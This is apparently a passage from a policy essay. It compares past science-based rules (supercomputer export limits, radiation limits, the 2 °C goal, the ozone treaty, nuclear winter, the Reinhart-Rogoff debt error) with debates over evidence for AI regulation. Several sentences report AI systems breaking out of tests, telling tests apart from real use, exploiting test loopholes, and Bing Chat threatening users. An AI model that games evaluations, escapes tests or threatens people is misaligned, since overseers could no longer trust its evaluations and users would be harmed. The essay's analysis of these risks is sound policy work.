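| 3 °C | 444 |
| 4 °C | 396 |
| 4.5 °C | 381 |

Under the old range for climate sensitivity, the world could have passed the limit in about 2006 or still been decades away from it. In 1996 the EU ministers said concentrations should stay below 550 parts per million. At a sensitivity of 3 °C, that ceiling would allow about 2.9 °C of warming. The ministers' temperature goal remained in use, but the concentration they had paired with it soon looked far too high.

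### The three cases compared

| | Supercomputer limit | Radiation limits | 2 °C goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can check | A machine's theoretical speed | A person's dose | The planet's temperature |
| What they can't check | How buyers use the machine | The harm from very small doses | Whether 2 °C is "safe" |
| Who can change it | The president, after reporting to Congress | The NRC, after public comment | Nearly 200 governments together |
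| How fast the world moves | Speeds doubled in a year or two | A given dose does the same damage as in the 1950s | Warming of about 0.2 °C a decade |

In each case, the quantity in the rule was much easier to measure than the harm behind it. A rough limit could still last if a given amount of that quantity stayed equally harmful. A millirem is as harmful now as it was in 1957, so regulators could argue for decades about whether harm rises in proportion to dose without the limits becoming obsolete. Each supercomputer limit went out of date within a year or two, and compute thresholds for AI have the same weakness.

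Reviews of numerical limits did more good when someone had to produce the evidence. The supercomputer limit was easy to change, and presidents revised it seven times between 1993 and 2002, but GAO found their justifications inadequate. The UN climate talks were far slower, but governments had agreed in 2010 to review whether 2 °C was strict enough. The experts who carried out that review reported in 2015 that 2 °C should not be regarded as a safe level, and the Paris Agreement added the 1.5 °C ambition later that year.

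An arbitrary number can still be useful when agreeing on a number matters more than finding the best one. The 2 °C goal let analysts add up countries' promises after the 2009 Copenhagen summit and show that they were too weak to meet it. The radiation limits gave employers a fixed ceiling, and the linear model let them add doses from different sources into a single total. The effect of the supercomputer limits after the Cold War is much harder to judge. GAO reported in 2002 that the United States had been unable to monitor the use of many of the computers it exported to countries such as China, so nobody could know whether the limits had delayed any weapon.

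## Earlier findings acted on before they were settled: ozone, nuclear winter and public debt

Governments have also drawn on research findings that scientists were still disputing. In one case, later evidence confirmed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone layer. In another, scientists still disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the planet. In a third, a graduate student found serious errors in an influential paper on government debt three years after it was published.

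### How choosing cases by outcome misleads

Writers who think early action is reckless can list scares that came to nothing, and writers who think delay is dangerous can list warnings that officials ignored. Even if every case is accurate, the lists can't show how often early action turns out well, because the writers chose the cases by their outcomes, which is a form of selection bias.

The record of past cases can be skewed without anyone intending it, because some endings make better stories. As an invented example, suppose officials acted on 100 unsettled findings, of which 80 held up and 20 failed. If historians wrote about half of the failures but only one in 20 of the successes, readers would know of ten failures and four successes. Judging from those cases, they would think 71% of such findings fail, when only 20% did.

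Choosing cases with different endings makes the comparison fairer, but the share that failed still depends on which cases are chosen. To estimate how often such findings fail, researchers would have to list findings when officials first used them and then follow every one. Ozone, nuclear winter and public debt are more useful for seeing how errors came to light and what happened next.

### Ozone: a treaty before the cause of the hole was known

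Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, proposed in 1974 that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction cycle releases the chlorine atom at the end, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

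This was a prediction from chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss caused by CFCs. Manufacturers argued that governments should wait for such measurements before restricting a useful product. Rowland himself recalled that it "seemed ludicrous" that underarm deodorants could affect the whole planet, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The estimates also kept changing. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, more than 16% in 1979 and only 2 to 4% in 1984. The industry's doubts therefore had some basis, and by 1984 the danger seemed to be shrinking.

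The United States had already passed a law in 1977 that made regulation the default even while the science was uncertain. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, credits a congressional staff member, Radford Byerly, with most of the law's wording. In 1978 regulators banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays. This first step was fairly cheap, because other propellants existed, and CFCs remained legal in refrigerators.

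In March 1985, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months later, so the discovery could not have prompted the convention, although the Centre for Public Impact says it did. The ozone loss was far larger than existing models could explain, which was alarming but also showed that the theory was incomplete.

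The British scientists who reported the ozone hole in 1985 suggested a link to CFCs, but other researchers thought changes in air circulation might explain it. Aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The National Security Archive (2024) nevertheless describes the 1985 report as finding that CFCs were to blame.

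Formal talks had taken only nine months. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that few observers had expected governments to agree on strong controls. They did so for economic as well as scientific reasons. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that President Reagan's economic advisers helped sway his cabinet. DuPont, which had about a quarter of the CFC market, had patented a process for making a leading substitute in 1980. Dialogue Earth argues that as substitutes appeared, the case for action came to depend less on scientific certainty and more on economic benefit. The ozone treaty is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that governments will accept high costs when the science is uncertain.

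The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak. Members agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it, and to review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using reports from expert panels. Members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty, and the result binds all of them. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* calls this design clever because it lets members respond to new evidence.

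The reference article *Montreal Protocol* lists scientific assessments in 1989, 1991, 1994, 1998 and 2002. The 1989 panel found the original cuts inadequate, and a year later governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. After the 1991 assessment they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Because the treaty was already in place, they only had to argue about how strict it should be.

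### Nuclear winter: a forecast nobody can test

In 1983 five American scientists, Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan (TTAPS), simulated the climate after a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Burning cities would send sooty smoke into the stratosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight. After many of the larger wars they simulated, land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C.

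The forecast depends on a chain of estimates, which Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, divide into the war scenario, the fires and their fuel, the smoke, how high it rises and how it circulates. In simplified form, the soot that reaches the stratosphere is:

S = F × b × e × h

F is the fuel in the target areas, b the share that burns, e the soot from each tonne burned, and h the share of soot that rises high enough. Suppose each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction (an invented figure). If the errors are independent, S could typically be wrong by a factor of about four, but if all four go the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of 16.

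Carl Sagan announced the nuclear winter result on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine with more than ten million readers. The paper appeared in *Science* eight weeks later. Other scientists had already reviewed the work at a workshop, according to Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt*, a summary of a book on scientific controversies, so critics who accuse Sagan of seeking publicity before peer review are only partly right. But readers of *Parade* couldn't yet look up the paper, and the article stressed the worst case without discussing the caveats in detail.

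Sagan (1983) also argued in his *Parade* article, *Nuclear Winter*, that countries had far more weapons than deterrence required, noting that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or more. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reports that he wanted fewer than 1,000 weapons. In a *Foreign Affairs* article the same winter, Sagan (1983) wrote that people should hold apocalyptic predictions to higher standards of evidence, which the *Parade* article did not meet.

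As Ossoff (2016) explains, the model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air above a planet with no oceans. This was an obvious weakness, because oceans cool slowly and moderate the temperature on land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model with oceans and found a milder effect. They called it "nuclear fall", now widely known as "nuclear autumn", and thought it would be apocalyptic only in the very worst case. The correction came in less than three years, from climate modellers who took the danger seriously.

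Both sides in the argument over nuclear weapons claimed support from the nuclear winter research. Disarmament campaigners saw it as a reason to cut arsenals. The US Defense Department, which Congress had ordered to assess the research, said in 1985 that the possible effects on climate strengthened the case for deterrence. It rejected the idea that fear of a nuclear winter would restrain the Soviet Union and so allow the United States to relax.

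Accounts differ on how much the nuclear winter finding influenced policy, even within the Nuclear Threat Initiative's publications. *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* credits Sagan with changing the debate about whether anyone could win a nuclear war. *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023) describes the consequences of nuclear use as "only incidental" to nuclear policy ever since. Both may be right, because a finding can change public debate and have little effect on war plans. Scouras and colleagues think official interest faded mainly because the Cold War ended, but also because the possible remedies were impractical and the science had become politicised.

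Research revived in 2007, when scientists began to model a smaller war between India and Pakistan. Most studies found global effects, but a team at Los Alamos found almost none. Scouras and colleagues note that the studies are hard to compare because many leave out details of the war they assume. Some take their starting quantity of smoke from earlier papers. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for much of the recent research on oceans, food and ecosystems after a nuclear war.

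Congress then asked for an independent review, but the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle the dispute. Its committee did no modelling of its own, but found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than countries now have, and that some had assumed countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half was more likely. The committee considered fires and their emissions among the most uncertain parts of the problem, partly because modern cities may not burn like those of the 1940s. It proposed four scenarios, from one detonation to 2,000, and recommended that teams compare their models systematically, as climate scientists do.

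*Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) argues that nuclear planners should have to take these effects into account now. More than 40 years after TTAPS, the basic mechanism remains plausible, but the size of the effect is still disputed.

### Public debt: the missing five countries

The Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff circulated "Growth in a Time of Debt" in January 2010. They sorted each country's yearly data into four groups by government debt as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), and compared economic growth across the groups. In 20 rich countries between 1946 and 2009, growth averaged 2.8% a year when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when debt was above 90%. Median growth fell less, from 2.9% to 1.6%.

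Politicians who wanted austerity (spending cuts or tax rises to reduce government borrowing) quickly took up the 90% figure. George Osborne, who became Britain's finance minister that May, had already cited it in a lecture. *How An Excel Error Guided Conservative Economic Policies After The Great Recession*, in The Economics Dispatch, quotes him as saying that "the latest research suggests" large risks to growth above about 90%. In 2013 Paul Ryan, who chaired the budget committee of the US House of Representatives, called the same work "conclusive empirical evidence" in his budget plan. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) points out that Ryan cited no other evidence on how high debt affects growth.

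Economists had raised serious objections from the start. Paul Krugman writes in The New York Review of Books that in July 2010 two critics identified a misreading of American data from just after the Second World War. They also pointed out that slow growth may cause high debt, because a weak economy brings in less tax.

The critics couldn't check the calculation. Salon (2013) quotes the economist Dean Baker complaining in 2010 that Reinhart and Rogoff would not share their data. Rogoff (2013), in *The Debate Over Public Debt*, rejected the charge and said he and Reinhart were among the few contributors to the conference proceedings who had posted any data. Herndon and colleagues' account helps to explain the disagreement: Reinhart and Rogoff had posted historical figures for each country, but not the exact series, years and methods behind their results.

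Thomas Herndon was a graduate student who had repeatedly failed to reproduce the paper's results. His professors at first assumed the mistake was his, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). He asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their working spreadsheet, received it on 4 April 2013, and posted a critique with Michael Ash and Robert Pollin 11 days later. They objected to three things:

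- **A formula that stopped too early.** It left out the first five countries in alphabetical order, from Australia to Denmark.
- **Missing years.** The averages omitted years just after the war when Australia, Canada and New Zealand had high debt and mostly grew.
- **Equal weight for each country.** One year of high debt in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain.

Only seven countries remained in the group with debt above 90%. Their averages, for Greece, Ireland, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Britain and the United States in that order, gave the published result:

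(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) / 7 ≈ −0.1

The −7.9 was New Zealand's growth in 1951, which was also miscopied from −7.6. The other six countries average 1.2%. With the missing data restored and every year in every country counted equally, growth averages 2.2% when debt is above 90% of GDP. The formula error, the best known of the mistakes, would on its own have lowered that average only to 1.9%.

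Herndon and colleagues' weighting is also open to question because, as they partly acknowledge, 19 consecutive years in Britain are not 19 independent tests of what debt does. But even when each country is weighted equally, the complete data give average growth of 1.9%, not the original figure.

### What Reinhart and Rogoff conceded

In *Debt, Growth and the Austerity Debate*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) admitted the formula error but "vehemently" disputed the charges of selective exclusion and odd weighting. In May they published their own recalculation in *Errata* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013). Average growth when debt was above 90% of GDP was either 2.0% or 1.0%, depending on which historical series they used for New Zealand. The median, which they considered more reliable, was 2.5% or 1.9%, compared with 2.9% for the next-lower debt group. The median therefore fell by either 0.4 or 1.0 percentage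 points, but Herndon and colleagues, who had accused them of selecting data, quoted only the 0.4.

Reinhart and Rogoff also denied having claimed that 90% was a "magic threshold". In a separate note in August 2010, they had compared it to a speed limit, since a crash doesn't go from unlikely at 54 miles per hour to nearly certain at 56. But they had written in the paper itself that there was no obvious link between debt and growth until debt reached "a threshold of 90 percent". When Herndon and colleagues divided the top group in two, they found a gradual decline in growth, with no sharp drop at 90%. Growth averaged 2.4% with debt between 90% and 120% of GDP, and 1.6% above that.

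The broader association between high debt and slower growth remained after the reanalysis. In a 2012 study of 26 long periods of high debt, Reinhart, Rogoff and a co-author found average growth of 2.3%, compared with 3.5% at other times. Neither that study nor the reanalysis established how much of the difference debt had caused.

### Would austerity have come anyway?

There is good evidence that governments would have cut spending without the paper. Krugman cites an account of a meeting in early February 2010 at which finance ministers from seven large economies agreed to stop trying to stimulate growth. By then the paper had been circulating for only a few weeks. Greece's debt crisis, which began in late 2009, had given supporters of austerity a much more vivid example.

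The Oxford economist Wren-Lewis thinks the academic debate had "zero impact" on politicians, who used economists such as Rogoff to make a policy they already wanted look credible. Krugman agrees that leaders used research mostly for support, but he thought exposing the errors might turn out to have changed policy.

Austerity continued in Europe after the reanalysis, which is consistent with the paper not having caused it but doesn't prove it, because governments seldom rewrite their budgets when one study fails. The paper may have made the cuts easier to defend or discouraged some opponents. The Conversation's *We still don't know if austerity works* takes seriously the idea that politicians use papers as props, but allows that events might otherwise have gone differently.

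### The three cases compared

| | Ozone | Nuclear winter | Public debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence when officials used it | Well-understood chemistry, but uncertain size and an unexplained hole | A simple model of an event that had never happened | One set of averages, with early objections about cause and effect |
| Who could check it | Chemists in laboratories, and scientists with aircraft and satellites | Teams with their own climate models | Anyone with the working spreadsheet |
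| Were the data open? | Largely, and new measurements were possible | The main method was, but later studies often omitted details of the war | Country figures were, but the working spreadsheet was not |
| Time to correction | About two years from the treaty to the first assessment | Under three years for the first major correction; the size is still disputed | About three years, but 11 days once critics had the spreadsheet |
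| What correction changed | Governments tightened the limits | Forecasts became milder; little visible effect on nuclear policy | The estimate changed; little visible effect on austerity |

### Which AI claims are similar?

Compute thresholds, like the 90% debt figure, are set at round numbers even though the underlying relation probably changes gradually. Reinhart and Rogoff's speed limit comparison fits compute thresholds better than it fits the 2010 paper, because Heim and Koessler defend the thresholds only as a first filter, while the paper presented 90% as something found in the data. The resemblance to the debt figure is much stronger when someone treats 10^25 or 10^26 operations as the point where danger begins.

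The debt case is also a warning about METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. Herndon obtained Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet by asking for it, but other researchers can't get the redacted evidence that way. However, METR was examining someone else's work, while Reinhart and Rogoff were presenting their own.

Nuclear winter is the closest match for the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Nobody can test either forecast directly, both depend on several uncertain steps, and people who favour opposite policies can cite either one. But nuclear winter researchers can measure the smoke from large fires and compare their models, while the survey figures on extinction are opinions with no shared model behind them. Nuclear winter researchers can't run a small-scale trial of a nuclear war, but AI researchers can test existing systems for some of the behaviour that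 worries them, such as breaking out of a test, which they have now seen happen.

Concern about AI and biological weapons began much like concern about ozone, with a plausible mechanism and official action before the key measurements. The two cases have differed since then. Later measurements confirmed what CFCs were doing, but the laboratory trial of AI's help to novices was inconclusive. Developers also release new AI models before researchers finish testing the old ones, whereas the way CFCs react with ozone doesn't change from year to year.

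A few companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas AI companies have no obvious harmless product that would earn them the same money. This difference weakens the ozone comparison, which may appeal to people who want AI rules soon because the ozone case turned out well. AI regulators could more easily copy the ozone treaty's reviews. The EU's arrangement is closer to the treaty's than California's is, because the European Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation.

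## Whether policy may rest on contested research

The governments that restricted CFCs and the politicians who cited the 90% debt figure both relied on research that experts were still disputing. The CFC research held up and the debt figure did not, so neither case settles whether officials should act on such research at all. In the debate over AI, the simplest argument against doing so is:

1. Policy needs settled evidence.
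2. Research on AI's dangers is unsettled.
3. So governments should wait.

Few people say outright that policy should never rest on contested research. But in 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to California's SB 1047, saying there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI", meaning the risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote both statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) and argue against waiting for such evidence.

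### How much evidence is enough?

No amount of evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Testers should be much surer that a drug has no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

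Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. A simple calculation shows how it affects policy. Suppose a rule costs K whether or not the claim behind it is true, and prevents a share e of a harm H if the claim is true. The rule is worth its cost if the probability p that the claim is true satisfies:

p > K / (e × H)

Suppose a rule costs $10 million and would prevent half of a $1 billion harm that contested research predicts. The rule is worth adopting if the prediction has more than a 2% chance of being true, so an official could reasonably support it while thinking the prediction was probably false. But if the rule would prevent only 1% of the harm, it would break even only if the prediction were certain.

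The formula is much less useful when the harm is human extinction. A large enough harm can justify almost any rule at almost any probability, and the available probability estimates are mostly opinions. High stakes reduce the evidence a rule needs, but its supporters still have to show that the danger is credible and that the rule would help.

Some philosophers replied to Rudner that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave others to decide what to do. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted a hypothesis about its value. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answers the objection. The dispute matters less for policy, because an official who receives a probability still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on.

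### Judgements that officials never see

Scientists make some of these decisions long before officials see a result. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives the example of a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts in 1990 could not readily agree, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their count.

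A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will probably miss some cancers, which may lead to rules that are too weak. Treating them all as cancer will probably raise false alarms, and companies may pay for unnecessary rules. Researchers can often keep either tendency from distorting a comparison by not telling pathologists which animals received the chemical. Here that was impossible at the two higher doses, because dioxin had caused other liver damage that the pathologists could recognise.

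The size of a study also affects which mistakes are likely. The Dow researchers used 50 female rats at each dose. If a dose caused cancer in one extra rat in 100, a group of 50 would contain no extra cases about 60% of the time (0.99^50). A dose may therefore look safe only because its effects are too rare for a study of that size to detect. Adding animals helps, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats.

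Douglas does not think values should determine what is true. Wanting strict rules is not evidence that dioxin causes cancer. An official can honestly call a claim uncertain but serious enough to act on, as US nuclear regulators did when they kept their model of low-dose radiation. But the official should not call the claim established just because acting on it seems prudent.

### Unsettled in what respect?

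Research on AI's dangers is unsettled, but some parts are much better supported than others. There is good evidence that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, but little that it makes the model more dangerous. A duty to report large training runs requires only that the resulting models be worth a closer look, whereas a ban on training them would need a much stronger claim.

Evidence can also include more than harm that has already happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. That is a good reason to take predictions seriously in general, but it helps less with AI, because the nuclear prediction is based on well-tested physics and forecasts of AI catastrophe have no comparable theory.

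Claims that AI is limited or harmless are also often unsettled. After GPT-5's disappointing release, two officials announced that events had disproved fears of rapid progress. People who want settled evidence before governments regulate should want it before officials make such announcements too. If applied evenly, that standard would rule out many justifications for leaving AI alone.

### The evidence dilemma

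The International AI Safety Report calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". The 2025 edition warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) instead describes the danger of acting too early as "entrenching ineffective interventions". This description is better, because an ineffective rule does much less damage if legislators can easily drop it.

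Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they leave the dilemma unresolved. But they give a reason to doubt that waiting will bring clear evidence. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

### Do demands for evidence serve delay?

Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information. If a compute threshold only requires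 companies to register their models, they see the main drawback as some companies doing more paperwork than regulators intended.

Casper and colleagues also think the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies control so much of it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft worked on a fix but never published a report on the cause. Companies may also have a legal reason to avoid writing dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit.

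The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels is less convincing. Companies in both industries did demand more proof to delay regulation, and S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later called such demands "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues place statements about tobacco, climate change and AI side by side with the subjects hidden and ask readers to guess which is which. The wording is strikingly similar, but by 1965, the date of the tobacco statement, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

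The work that Casper and colleagues criticize includes a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper's team found that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The complaint is fair, and a later article by many of the same people does list such ties, but the missing disclosures don't show that the 2024 article's argument is wrong.

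The two groups agree on more than this dispute suggests. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which recommends policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful incidents. Casper and colleagues want all of these too. Both groups would let governments require information now but want better evidence before governments impose heavy restrictions. This approach does not resolve the hardest cases, where a restriction would come too late if governments waited for the evidence, because a company can document a dangerous model thoroughly and still release it.

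### The cost of acting on a false claim

A rule based on a false claim wastes money and may give people a false sense of security. It can also be hard to remove, as President Clinton found when he wanted to end the supercomputer controls. When a prominent warning turns out to be wrong, people may be slower to believe the next one.

These losses vary greatly with the rule. A company that registers a harmless model loses some staff time. Banning that model would also deprive its users of any benefit it could have brought, a loss that is easy to overlook because nobody can identify who would have benefited. Casper and colleagues' argument for acting on weak evidence is therefore strongest for light duties, and they would need other arguments to justify anything heavier.

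### When more research feeds the dispute

Bommasani's group and Casper's group both expect better evidence to improve policy. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, gives reasons to doubt this. He argues that a complicated problem yields so many legitimate facts that each side can assemble a set that suits its values, which he calls an "excess of objectivity". Researchers' training can add to the disagreement. In disputes over genetically modified crops, for example, he expects molecular biologists to be more inclined to see a crop's intended benefits, and ecologists to be more alert to unintended effects on other species.

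His clearest example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. The site's safety depended partly on how fast water moved through the rock. In the early 1980s hydrologists estimated 4 to 10 millimetres a year, but they soon lowered this to 0.1 to 1, and further studies supported the lower range for over a decade. Under pressure from critics, the Energy Department later dug a tunnel to the level of the proposed site, 300 metres down. Researchers found water there containing isotopes from atmospheric nuclear tests, so the water had taken less than 50 years to arrive. Outside experts put the rate at 1 to 30 millimetres a year. Attempts to repeat the isotope analysis gave inconsistent results, and after 20 years of research the uncertainty seemed to have grown.

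The research was still useful because it exposed an estimate that was probably too low and that suited the department responsible for building the site. A wide range that reflects what people know is better than a narrow one that is wrong. The Yucca Mountain case is also a good reason to let outsiders check official research, even if their work prolongs the dispute.

Sarewitz thinks people should settle disputes about values through politics before they expect science to help. He compares environmental disputes with the 2000 US presidential election, which came down to 537 votes in Florida, where officials had excluded more than 175,000 spoiled or unclear ballots. Experts could have argued for years over which ballots were valid, but the courts ended the matter in 36 days, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the procedure. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*,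 published in Issues in Science and Technology, raises the related objection that scientific debates are often restricted to people with credentials, which makes them a poor place to argue about values.

Experiments can't settle some disagreements over AI, such as how much risk people should accept in return for faster medical research, or who should bear that risk. But experiments can help determine whether a chatbot makes a novice better at laboratory work, and legislators who ignored the answer would be choosing without knowing what they were giving up.

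### What a policy of waiting assumes

Leaving the rules as they are is also a decision, and it has assumptions of its own. Someone who wants to wait for better evidence on AI is relying on most of the following:

- Any harm that happens in the meantime will be limited or reversible.
- Existing laws can deal with it.
- Someone will gather the missing evidence and publish it.
- Officials will recognise when they have enough.
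- It will still be possible to act by then.

These assumptions are reasonable for many uses of AI. If an online shop's chatbot gives bad advice, customers complain, consumer law applies and the shop can switch the chatbot off. The assumptions are much less reasonable for a powerful open-weight model, which its developer can't recall.

A clean safety record is not always reassuring. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes were one reason engineers neglected warnings. If companies don't have to investigate or disclose dangers, governments may also wait for evidence that nobody is collecting.

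People who favour waiting could strengthen their position by saying in advance what would change their minds. Otherwise they can treat any new study as another reason to wait for the next one. Supporters of a rule could likewise strengthen theirs by saying what evidence would persuade them to repeal it. In 2025, 12 AI companies published or updated plans for managing risks as their models improve, according to Bengio and colleagues, but most such commitments are still voluntary. Limits set in advance still require judgement, as Anthropic found when its trial of Claude Opus 4 came close to one.

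### Ways to keep an assumption open to revision

Legislators who act on an uncertain claim can make it easier for their successors to change course.

| Method | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| State the assumption in the law | The EU's AI Act calls compute an approximation of capability | Readers can see what to dispute, but some summaries drop the caveat |
| Require a yearly review | California's SB 53 | The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and legislators may ignore them |
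| Let a regulator change the number | The EU's compute threshold | By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update |
| Let the president change it and explain why to Congress | The US supercomputer limit | Presidents changed it often, but auditors found their reasons inadequate |
| Set an expiry date | The US export control law of 1979 | It lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the rules in force under emergency powers until a new law passed in 2018 |

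The AI laws are too new to show which method works best. A rule subject to review stays in force unless someone changes it, while a rule with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. This is one reason to put an expiry date on a rule that would do serious damage if the claim behind it were false, and to use a review where losing the rule would be more dangerous. Expiry dates also help a rule's opponents, who only have to block its renewal. The export control law shows that even an expiry date may not force a real reconsideration.

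Officials may need to replace the measure as well as the number, as the California report recommends. Replacing the measure can take much longer. Officials replaced the measure of supercomputer speed about six years after the government's own experts called it invalid.

A review depends on the evidence available to the reviewers. The ozone treaty's scheduled reviews worked well partly because expert panels had to report on new findings. For AI, Casper and colleagues propose 15 ways to produce evidence, including model registration, outside risk assessments, records of compute use and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. Britain, Canada and the United States had each put only one into effect, a government institute to study AI. California has since adopted several others in SB 53. The count covers what the laws require and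 does not assess the quality of the resulting evidence.

Outside access makes companies' evidence easier to check. AI companies' terms of service often forbid users from trying to bypass a model's safeguards, which safety researchers may need to do. In 2024 about 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection for good-faith work of this kind. The best evidence that access helps comes from cases in other fields, such as the debt spreadsheet that Thomas Herndon obtained and the tunnel at Yucca Mountain.

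Researchers can also record their doubts in a form that is harder to lose. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety research, with a three-level score for how well a paper follows them. A separate four-level disclosure scale lets researchers document dangerous or commercially confidential findings without publishing everything. The code is meant to make safety claims easier to audit, but a high score would not certify that an AI system is safe.

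In a trial of the scoring on eight papers, agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This suggests that people can apply the scores fairly consistently, but not that the code makes research more reliable. The papers scored close to zero for keeping a structured list of uncertainties and estimating the risk that remained. Most alignment papers in Navaie's separate pilot discussed their limitations, but in ordinary prose, which is easy to leave out of a summary. A researcher who adopts the code when others do not may be at a disadvantage against rivals who publish faster and admit less, so journals and funders would probably have to require it of everyone.
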